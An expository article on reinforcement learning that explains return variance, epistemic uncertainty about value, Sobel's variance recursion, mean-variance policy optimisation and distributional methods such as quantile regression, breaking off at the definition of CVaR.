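# Return variance and uncertainty about expected value in reinforcement learning

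## Random returns, unknown environments and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The agent often cannot predict how much reward a course of action will bring. The outcome may depend on chance, or the agent may know too little about its environment to predict even the average reward. Researchers express both kinds of uncertainty as variances and compute them with equations of nearly the same form, although the two variances measure different things.

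One agent earns 1 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and it has seen thousands of tosses, half of them heads. Another agent is about to try a route for the first time. It knows only that the route earns either 1 on every trip or 0 on every trip, with equal probability. Both agents predict a mean reward of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 for their next attempt. After one trip, the second agent will know what the route always earns, whereas another toss won't change the coin's odds.

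*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with two coins, one known to be fair and one that lands either always heads or always tails. The predictions for the two coins are the same for a single flip but differ for two flips. With the fair coin, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of one quarter. With the unknown coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of one half, and a mixed result is impossible. An agent that wants heads and can choose a coin each round should therefore flip the unknown coin first, keep it if it shows heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten rounds this plan yields 7.25 heads on average, against 5 for the fair coin alone, but it has no advantage when there is only one round.

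*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent that thinks a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads on each toss with one that thinks the coin either always lands heads, with probability two thirds, or always lands tails, with probability one third. Both agents give tails a one-third chance on the next toss, but the first gives five tails in a row a chance of 1 in 243, while the second gives it a chance of 1 in 3.

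Trained neural networks show the same gap. Osband, Wen and colleagues tested several methods, including an ensemble and a variant that adds a fixed random function to each network. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task, whose disagreement is used to measure what they have not learned. Predictions were scored by their distance from the true probabilities, so lower scores are better. On single labels the two methods scored almost the same, 0.128 for the ensemble and 0.129 for the variant. On ten labels predicted jointly, the ensemble scored 1.356 and the variant 1.015. In a test of repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, methods with better joint scores tended to do better, while single-label scores had no significant correlation with success.

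### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and it may involve chance.

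Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that one run actually yields:

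$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Two runs from the same state under the same policy can yield different returns, so the return is a random quantity. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy in a given environment. Since the return equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onward, taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for value:

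$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation is over actions drawn from the policy and next states drawn from the environment. With finitely many states, this gives a system of linear equations, one for each state, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. An agent can therefore compute the expected return from one-step quantities, without simulating whole runs.

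A value is an expected return, so it doesn't measure how much returns vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, with robotics and finance in mind, that two actions may have the same expected return and very different risks. The return variance measures the spread of the return around its value when the environment's probabilities are fixed.

The Bellman equation also takes the transition probabilities as given, but a learning agent seldom knows them. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with observed transitions into a posterior. The same state and policy can have a different value in each possible environment, so the value is uncertain too. Its variance across these environments, under the posterior, is the posterior variance of value. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement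 Learning* (2016), Mannor and colleagues derived an approximation to this variance in 2007 that an agent can largely calculate from its data.

All this assumes one unknown environment that stays the same. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) separates this "static" case, where nature draws the transition probabilities once, from the "resampled" case, where it draws new ones independently at every step. If the route from the opening example were randomly made good or bad again before each trip, you would learn nothing about the next trip from the last one, and the route would behave exactly like the coin. Below, "unknown environment" means the static case unless stated otherwise. Finding the policy with the best average over several possible environments is NP-hard in the static case (no known algorithm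 solves every instance efficiently), while step-by-step Bellman methods handle the resampled case well.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance and is not reduced by more data of the same kind, whereas epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge, which more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the word's meaning as of the coin flip, but looking in a dictionary removes only the uncertainty about the word.

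The terms are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Writers on modelling later used them to split the total uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, and machine learning researchers adopted that usage in the 2010s.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but at a slowing rate. In problems like estimating a coin's bias, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that going from 10 to 1,000 tosses cuts the uncertainty tenfold, while the next 1,000 tosses cut it only by a further factor of 1.41. However many tosses have been observed, the chance that a fair coin lands heads on the next one is still 50 percent.

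The phrase "of the same kind" matters in the definition of aleatoric uncertainty because a new sensor that measured how the coin left the thumb might make some of the apparent chance predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty looks blurry on closer inspection. But once the states, actions and observations are fixed, the split is clear enough to calculate with. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) apply this split to the return in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. Random transitions and the policy's random choices make the return aleatorically uncertain, and limited data about the environment make it epistemically uncertain.

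### The law of total variance

An agent about to start a run faces both at once. The variance of the next return as the agent sees it, with chance and ignorance both included, is the total predictive variance. A standard result of probability theory, the law of total variance, splits it in two. The total variance of the return equals the average return variance across the possible environments plus the variance of the value across them. With D for the agent's data, M for an environment drawn from the posterior, and V<sub>M</sub> for the value in that environment:

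$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{M \mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid M)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{M \mid D}\big(V_M\big)$$

To prove the law, we can write the return minus the agent's overall average prediction as the sum of two differences: the return minus the value in M, and that value minus the overall average. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. Within any one environment, returns average out to the value, so the cross term averages to zero. The averages of the two squares are the two terms of the law.

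*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the same identity to neural networks, with the uncertain network weights in place of the unknown environment. It labels the variance of the means epistemic and the mean of the variances aleatoric.

The calculations for the coin and the route take one line each. The table adds two intermediate cases, in which an attempt succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0.

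| What the agent believes about the chance of success | Average return variance | Posterior variance of value | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one half (the coin) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| As in the row above, after 5 successes and 5 failures | 0.231 | 0.019 | 0.250 |
| It is either 0 or 1 (the route) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

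The total is the same in every row because the variance of a payoff of 0 or 1 depends only on its mean, which is 0.5 throughout. Ten attempts reduce the posterior variance of value by more than three quarters but leave the total unchanged, so an agent that tracked only the total could not tell that it had learned anything. The average return variance rises because the data make extreme success rates less plausible. This is consistent with the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, since only the agent's estimate of the real environment's randomness changes.

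In problems with many steps, the two parts usually occur together. Benyamine and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in a start state. After each step it stays there with probability x, and otherwise moves to an end state that gives no further reward. The agent considers every x between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the start state is 1/(1 − 0.9x), which ranges from 1 to 10. Averaged over x, the return variance is about 2.21 and the variance of the value is about 3.45, for a total of 5.67. Uncertainty about x therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the total. If x is in fact 0.5, enough runs would eventually remove the uncertainty about the value, but a return variance of 1.13 would remain because the number of steps before the end state is random.

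### Why the two are easy to confuse

The two terms of the law are easy to confuse, partly because both are called "uncertainty", often with no adjective, and both are variances in squared units of reward. Their equations also look similar. Discounting multiplies the next state's return by γ, which multiplies its variance by γ². The factor γ² therefore appears both in the recursion for return variance, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) traces to work by Sobel in 1982, and in the recursion that Luis and colleagues derive for the posterior variance of value. A reader who sees either equation without its definitions could easily mistake it for the other.

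The word "distribution" causes a similar mix-up. Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the probability distribution of the return, while a Bayesian agent holds a distribution over what the value might be. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plot the two side by side for a coin that has shown equal numbers of heads and tails. As the flips accumulate, the belief about the coin's bias narrows to a peak at one half, while the learned distribution of outcomes settles into two spikes at 0 and 1, the widest spread possible for a payoff in that range. They warn that treating one distribution as the other can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions, and that exploration needs the uncertainty in beliefs.

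Researchers disagree about which of these quantities an agent should compute. Some track return variance as a measure of the risk in a single run, and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) adds that human decision makers seem to understand variance well. Others, including Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, track uncertainty about value so that agents can seek out the parts of an environment where more data would show how best to act. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both, using the aleatoric part to avoid risky actions and the epistemic part to explore. The case for merging the two rests on an argument that Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute to Bayesians, that the source of uncertainty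 may make no difference to an agent that can neither decline to decide nor wait to learn more.

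## The case for tracking return variance, and the equation that computes it

An agent that knows every transition probability exactly has zero posterior variance of value, but it still cannot predict the return from its next run. The expected value is a good guide for someone who repeats a gamble many times and can absorb the bad runs, because the average return approaches the expected value. Someone who acts only once, or who would be ruined by one large loss, also has reason to consider the return variance.

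*Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods* (Bennett, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger has an appointment in 75 minutes. One route takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 minutes. The other takes 55 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the passenger will be late about 9 percent of the time on the second route and about 2 percent of the time on the first. An agent that loses one point per minute on the road and maximises its expected return will take the second route. More data won't change this choice, since the agent already knows both distributions.

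In a factory, a policy with high average quality may occasionally push the process into an unstable region. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists damaged equipment and wasted material among the consequences. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives the example of a machine that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants as much material as possible on each component but also wants the components to be alike, so low variance is part of the product's quality.

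Variance is closely related to several other measures of risk. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (Ma, Yu and Satir, 2019) shows that a common criterion based on exponential utility is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance when the agent's sensitivity to risk is small. If returns are roughly normal, the mean and variance also determine the chance that a return falls below any given threshold. Investors already use such quantities, including the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean return by the standard deviation of returns.

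The main objection to using variance is that it treats returns above the mean the same as returns below it. Take a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so an agent that subtracts a quarter of the variance from the mean scores it at −1.25. The agent therefore prefers a certain payoff of 0, even though the gamble never pays less than 0. For returns like these, an agent may need the whole return distribution, which distributional reinforcement learning estimates. Variance is more suitable where deviations in either direction do harm, as on the production line.

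### Sobel's recursion

An agent could estimate return variance by simulating many complete runs from every state. Sobel showed in 1982 that this is unnecessary, because return variance obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation. Bennett's thesis derives it as follows. Fix a policy, and let G′ be the return from the next state s′ onward, so that G = r + γG′. Subtracting V(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γV(s′) on the right, gives

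$$G - V(s) = \underbrace{\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]}_{\delta} + \gamma\big[G' - V(s')\big]$$

The first bracket, δ, is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which the outcome of one step changes the predicted return. The second bracket is the difference between what the rest of the run yields and what the agent expects on arriving at s′. Squaring both sides gives

$$\big(G - V(s)\big)^2 = \delta^2 + 2\gamma\,\delta\,\big[G' - V(s')\big] + \gamma^2\big[G' - V(s')\big]^2$$

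Now average each term over all runs from s. On the left this gives the return variance at s, which we can write σ²(s). The cross term averages to zero. To see why, hold the reward and the next state fixed. Then δ is a fixed number, and by the Markov property the return from s′ still averages V(s′), whatever happened before. The last term averages to γ² times the expected return variance at the next state. In the first term, δ itself averages to zero by the Bellman equation, so the average of δ² is the variance of r + γV(s′). The result is the return-variance Bellman equation:

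$$\sigma^2(s) = \operatorname{Var}\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(s')\big]$$

The γ² appears because squaring the difference also squares the discount in front of it. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that return variance is a sum of one-step variances, with the one t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power 2t. Distant randomness is therefore discounted more heavily in the variance than distant rewards are in the value. With γ = 0.99, the weights on future rewards add up to 100, while those on future one-step variances add up to about 50.

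The environment of Benyamine and colleagues from the previous section, where the agent earns 1 per step until it leaves the start state, can be used to check the recursion. With a probability of staying of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of the start state is 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.818. The reward is certain, so the one-step variance comes only from whether the discounted next value is 1.636 or 0, and it equals 0.669. The end state has no variance, and the agent stays in the start state half the time, so the recursion becomes σ² = 0.669 + 0.81 × 0.5 × σ². This gives σ² = 1.125, which matches the 1.13 reported earlier. Using γ instead of γ² would give 1.22.

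The example also shows why the agent must know the value first. The one-step variance depends on how much the next states differ in value, so the agent has to solve the ordinary Bellman equation before it can write down the equation for variance. After that it faces a second linear system of the same size. In the matrix notation of Ma and colleagues, with P for the transition probabilities and θ for the vector of one-step variances, the solution is

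$$\sigma^2 = (I - \gamma^2 P)^{-1}\,\theta$$

They state the formula for rewards that depend only on the current state. To apply it to random rewards, they add the last transition and its reward to the state. Bennett's derivation makes this step unnecessary because it takes the variance of the reward and the discounted next value together.

### Second moments and linearity

A second way to compute return variance goes through the second moment, the expected square of the return. Squaring G = r + γG′ and averaging gives

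$$M(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')\big]$$

The variance is then M(s) − V(s)². In the example above, M is 4.431 and V² is 3.306, so the variance is again 1.125. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor build on this equation in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, using it without discounting for tasks that are certain to end.

They prefer it because it is linear in the two unknown functions, V and M. Sobel's equation is linear in the variance once V is known, but its one-step term contains squares of V, so it isn't linear in V and the variance together. Linearity matters when there are too many states to store a number for each. An agent must then approximate V and M, for example by weighted sums of a few features of the state, and usually no choice of weights satisfies the equations exactly. The agent can instead apply the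 right-hand sides of the equations to its current estimates and replace the results with the closest functions the features can express. Tamar and colleagues prove that this combined step is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different pairs of estimates closer together. Repeating it therefore leads to a single solution, whose error is at most a constant times the error of the best approximation the features allow. They use the same property to prove that two standard learning algorithms converge when extended to estimate V and M jointly.

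The final subtraction can turn a small error in M into a large error in the variance. Suppose the true value is 100 and the return variance is 1, so the second moment is 10,001. If the estimate of M is 0.1 percent too low, the computed variance is about −9. The error bound for M and V does not rule this out, and Tamar and colleagues add a constraint to one of their algorithms to keep the estimated variance positive.

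### Learning variance from samples

Both forms of the equation lead to methods for agents that observe transitions but don't know their probabilities. In temporal-difference learning, an agent moves its estimate of V(s) a little toward the observed r + γV(s′) after every step. A second temporal-difference learner can then estimate the variance, given a suitable quantity to use as its reward.

In the indirect method, the second learner uses r² + 2γrV(s′) as its reward and γ² as its discount factor. It learns M, and the agent subtracts the squared value from M to get the variance. In the direct method, the second learner also discounts by γ², but its reward is the squared temporal-difference error δ². By Sobel's recursion, the expected discounted sum of these squared errors is the return variance, so the agent doesn't need to subtract anything. Bennett proves that both methods agree with Sobel's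 formula whenever the value function is exact. The direct method takes about twice the time and memory of learning the value alone, and it outperformed the alternatives in Bennett's experiments. Bennett also proves that a modified version of the direct method, which keeps the weights within a fixed region, converges with linear approximation.

When the value function is wrong, neither route gives the true return variance. For example, a state that always gives a reward of 1 and then ends the run has zero return variance. If the agent's initial value estimate is 0, the first squared error is 1, and the direct learner records it as variance. Bennett shows that the direct target can serve as a proxy for either the return variance or the mean squared difference between returns and the *estimated* value, which is the variance plus the squared error of the estimate. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty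 can therefore include error from the agent's limited knowledge, especially early in training. This error shrinks as more data improves the value estimates, provided the features can represent the true values.

### Choosing a policy by mean and variance

So far the policy was fixed. An agent that wants to act on return variance usually maximises the mean return minus a multiple of its variance:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \beta \operatorname{Var}(G)$$

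The weight β sets how much expected return the agent will give up to reduce variance. A related criterion maximises expected return subject to an upper limit on the variance. Evaluating either criterion for a given policy is easy with Sobel's recursion, but finding the best policy is much harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's paper offered no algorithm for finding it.

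The difficulty is that Bellman's principle of optimality fails. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from any state the plan reaches. The principle holds for expected return, so an agent can work backwards from the last decision and choose the best action at each state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a counterexample with two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to stop with nothing or accept a draw that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the draw, it can take or refuse a guaranteed reward of 1. The table lists the scores of the agent's main options with β = 3 and no discounting.

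| Plan | Total if the draw pays 0 | Total if the draw pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw, then always take the reward | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Draw, then take the reward only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw, then always refuse the reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Under the best plan, the agent refuses a guaranteed reward after a lucky draw, because taking it would widen the gap between lucky and unlucky runs. Once the draw is over, refusing is senseless, because taking the reward adds 1 to the mean of the remaining return and nothing to its variance. An agent that replanned after the draw would abandon the original plan, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The best plan also depends on the reward already collected. A policy based only on the current state cannot carry it out,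 because the state after the draw is the same whether the draw was lucky or unlucky.

When the variance of the return is limited, an agent may earn more on average by acting at random. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which an agent chooses once between an action whose reward has mean 0 and variance 0 and another whose reward has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed 0.5. A deterministic agent has to choose the first action and earns 0, while an agent that chooses the second action with probability 0.25 stays within the limit and earns 0.25 on average.

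They also prove that deciding whether some policy achieves a given mean return within a given variance is NP-hard. The proof encodes the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each run has a one-half chance of ending immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add that number to its total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if these longer runs also end at 0, which is possible only if an equal split exists. For policies that see only the time and the current state, the policy problem is hard even when all the numbers are small.

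If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, linear programming can find a policy with a given mean and a variance within a given limit. The method adds the reward collected so far to the state, which makes the mean and the second moment linear in how often the agent visits each enlarged state. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the running time grows with the size of the rewards, not with the number of digits needed to write them down.

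Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, solve the penalised problem in two layers. They replace the unknown mean in the variance with a guess y, so the penalty becomes the expected squared distance of the total reward from y. With y fixed and the accumulated reward included in the state, the principle of optimality holds again, and the agent can work backwards. It then sets y to the mean total reward of the policy it has found and repeats. Xia and Yu prove that the best policy never needs to act at random, though it may need to remember the past, and that their algorithm reaches a local optimum.

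The example in the table shows how the algorithm can get stuck. If it starts from y = 1.5, the solution to the inner problem is to always take the reward. That plan has a mean of 1.5, so the guess doesn't change and the score stays at 0.75. If it starts from y = 1, it finds the better plan, which has a score of 1. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolio selection and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

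### Policy gradients and recent work

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly settled for gradual improvement. In a policy-gradient method, the policy has adjustable parameters, and the agent estimates from sampled runs how a small change in each would affect the objective. For the variance, this gradient is

$$\nabla \operatorname{Var}(G) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G]$$

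The last term multiplies two expectations, and estimating both from the same run gives a biased result. A common remedy is to keep a running estimate of the mean and update it much faster than the policy, so that the policy hardly changes while the estimate settles. Panda and colleagues credit Tamar and co-authors with establishing this two-speed scheme for variance. Later methods are often actor-critics, in which an actor holds the policy and a critic estimates values. Jain and colleagues add a second critic that learns return variance directly, so three components learn at three speeds. Xia and Yu object that gradient methods learn slowly, need very many samples and converge only locally, although in general their own algorithm also converges only locally.

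Panda and colleagues propose two methods meant to avoid the need for a second critic. One keeps ten extra tables of value estimates, each learned from a random half of the agent's experience, and subtracts a multiple of the variance across the tables. The other measures how much the value estimates have fluctuated during training. They tested both methods in a grid world and a continuous version of it. Rewards in a central region are noisy but have the same average as elsewhere, so only an agent that penalizes variance has a reason to avoid the region. Return variance late in training fell by up to 83 percent. In a case study on manufacturing high-temperature superconductors, the second method cut the standard deviation of the return by 63 percent.

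These are large reductions, but neither method estimates return variance. Differences between tables trained on different samples measure epistemic uncertainty about the value estimate. After one visit to a state with a fixed reward, only about half of the tables have been updated, so they differ even though the return there has no variance. With the shrinking learning rates that the convergence proof assumes, all the tables eventually converge to the same values, and the penalty fades even where returns remain random. The proof allows an inaccurate penalty as long as it stays bounded. In the grid world, using these differences in place of return variance does little harm, since noisy rewards also make the value estimates noisy. In an environment with predictable but seldom visited regions, the same penalty would steer the agent away from those regions merely because it hasn't learned about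 them.

Finance remains the main field of application. In *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) study an investor who doesn't know the market's parameters and may not sell borrowed assets. The investor learns by adding normally distributed noise to its trades. Individual exploratory trades may break the no-shorting rule, but their mean always satisfies it, and Li and colleagues prove that with a suitable amount of noise this mean is the optimal policy for the original problem. The method penalizes the randomness of wealth, while exploration deals with the investor's ignorance of the market.

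Another response to time inconsistency is to accept that the agent will reconsider. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) treats the agent at different times as different players in a game and looks for an equilibrium between them. In its portfolio example, the inconsistency comes from an unusual time preference, not a variance penalty. The learned values and policies varied considerably more than in the time-consistent case. With a variance penalty, such an equilibrium would score somewhat lower than the best plan, but the agent would actually follow it.

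### How return variance governs the speed of learning

Sobel's recursion is also useful for agents whose only objective is the mean return. The noisier the returns, the more samples an agent needs to estimate their average, and the recursion helps determine how many. In *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that can sample transitions from any state and action and must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns cannot exceed H = 1/(1 − γ), which is also roughly the number of steps that matter.

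With m samples for each state and action, the error in estimating the next state's value is about √(σ²/m), where σ² is the one-step variance of that value. These errors add up over H steps. If the one-step variance could be as large as H² everywhere, the total error would be about H²/√m, and keeping it below ε would take an m of about H⁴/ε². But by Sobel's recursion, the discounted one-step variances add up to the return variance, apart from a factor of γ². The return variance cannot exceed H², so the one-step variances average at most about H over the H steps. This reduces the total error to about H^1.5/√m, so an m of about H³/ε² is enough.

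With γ = 0.99, this is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Sidford and colleagues use the argument to design an algorithm whose sample requirement matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They trace the observation to several earlier papers, the oldest from 1999.

In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) apply a similar recursion to an agent that must explore by acting, in episodes of H steps, and learns only afterwards which rewards to pursue. Without rewards, the agent has no values to estimate while exploring, so it cannot compute the variance of its estimates. Ménard and colleagues instead bound the errors in the transition probabilities and use the recursion to control how those errors accumulate. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows with H³,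 compared with H⁴ for the best earlier method. The bonus that directs the agent to rarely visited states and actions shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n visits, faster than the usual 1/√n.

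## Distributional reinforcement learning: learning the whole spread of returns

A policy that returns −1 or 1 with equal probability has a mean return of 0 and a return variance of 1. So does a policy that returns −3 one time in ten and 1/3 otherwise. If a loss of 3 would ruin the agent, the second policy is far more dangerous, but an agent that knows only the mean and the variance cannot tell the two apart. Distributional reinforcement learning avoids this problem by estimating the probabilities of all possible returns.

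Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, build the approach on a distributional version of the Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

Here Z(s,a) is the random return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness on the right-hand side comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there onward.

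In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 per step and leaves the start state with probability 1/2 after each step, with γ = 0.9. The return is 1 with probability 1/2, 1.9 with probability 1/4, 2.71 with probability 1/8, and so on. This distribution satisfies the equation. Half the time, the agent leaves after the first step and the return is 1. The other half of the time, the return is 1 plus 0.9 times a new draw from the same distribution, which gives 1.9 with probability 1/4, 2.71 with probability 1/8, and so on.

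For a fixed policy, an agent can start from any guess at the distributions and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the equation. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the guesses converge to the true return distributions. Their proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Each update multiplies the largest distance between the guessed and true distributions, over all states and actions, by at most γ.

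If the agent also improves its policy as it learns, only the means are guaranteed to converge this quickly. Suppose one action always yields 0 and another yields −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent from one action to the other. The return distribution at earlier states then jumps between one spike at 0 and two spikes at −1 and 1. Bellemare and colleagues construct a case in which this switching never stops.

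### Recovering the variance recursion

Two equal distributions have equal variances. For a state s under a fixed policy, with G′ for the return from the next state onward, this means that

$$\sigma^2(s) = \operatorname{Var}(r + \gamma G')$$

We can split the variance of r + γG′ using the law of total variance, conditioning on the reward and the next state. Given both, r + γG′ has mean r + γV(s′) and variance γ²σ²(s′). The total variance is the variance of this mean plus the average of this variance, which is Sobel's recursion from the previous section. Both terms measure chance, because the law here averages over next states in one environment, not over possible environments.

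In an appendix proof, Bellemare and colleagues omit the first term, the variance of r + γV(s′), and conclude that every update shrinks differences in variance by a factor of γ². That is true only when the two guesses being compared have the same means. Suppose one guess is that the return is exactly 0 in both of two possible next states, and another is that it is exactly 0 in one and exactly 10 in the other. Both guesses have zero variance in each state. But if the agent is equally likely to reach either state, one update produces a variance of 0 from the first guess and 25γ² from the second.

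### Quantile regression step by step

An algorithm has to approximate the return distribution with a limited set of numbers. C51, introduced by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 evenly spaced returns, and a neural network outputs a probability for each. Discounting these returns and adding the reward usually moves them to values between the fixed ones, so the algorithm splits each moved return's probability between the two nearest fixed returns. The designer has to choose the range of returns in advance, and Bellemare and colleagues used −10 to 10 in their experiments.

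In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) instead fix the probabilities and learn the returns. For each action, the network outputs N numbers, θ₁ to θ<sub>N</sub>, each with probability 1/N. Each number estimates a quantile of the return. The return is at or below its quantile at level τ with probability τ. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal intervals between 0 and 1. Dabney and colleagues prove that the quantiles at these midpoints approximate the distribution as closely in Wasserstein distance as any N equally weighted points can.

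The network learns quantiles instead of means because its loss is asymmetric. Let u be a sampled return minus the current estimate. The loss at level τ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a return 1 above the estimate and 0.1 for a return 1 below it. Each sample above the estimate therefore raises it nine times as much as each sample below lowers it. These changes balance when nine in ten samples fall below the estimate, which makes it the 0.9 quantile. With a squared loss, they would balance at the mean.

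An agent in the middle of a run has no complete return to compare with its estimates, so it builds targets from its own predictions. For an observed transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm averages the N outputs for each action in s′ and picks the action a* with the highest average. It then forms N targets, r + γθ<sub>j</sub>(s′, a*), one for each output for a*. It compares every current estimate θ<sub>i</sub>(s, a) with every target, averages the loss over the targets and sums the results over the estimates. With the 200 quantiles that Dabney and colleagues used, each transition involves 40,000 comparisons. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets so that they don't shift at every step. The main version of the algorithm also rounds off the corner of the loss at u = 0, which makes training smoother.

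Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update followed by the quantile approximation still converges to a single solution. They tested the method in a two-room grid world with wind and random moves, where the distribution of returns from the first room has several peaks. With 32 quantiles, the learned distribution approached the one measured from 1,000 complete runs.

The variance of the N outputs estimates the return variance. In the example above, the exact quantiles at four levels are 1, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, which give a variance of 0.51. With 200 levels the variance is 1.11, close to the true value of 1.125. Both estimates are low because the midpoints leave out the variation within each slice of probability, which is largest in the long upper tail.

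In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the network takes the quantile level τ as an input and is trained on randomly drawn levels, so it can estimate the return's quantile at any level. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), Hoel, Wolff and Laine estimate the return variance by computing the variance of such a network's outputs at evenly spaced levels.

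The first distributional agents chose the action with the highest mean return, apart from occasional random moves, and didn't use the variance. The standard DQN algorithm chooses actions the same way but learns only the means, and the distributional agents played better. Across 57 Atari games, the median score as a percentage of a human baseline was 79 for DQN, 178 for C51 and 211 for quantile regression. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement, including steadier training and the benefit of learning many related predictions at once.

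### From a distribution to a cautious policy

An agent that wants to avoid bad runs can rank actions by conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns:

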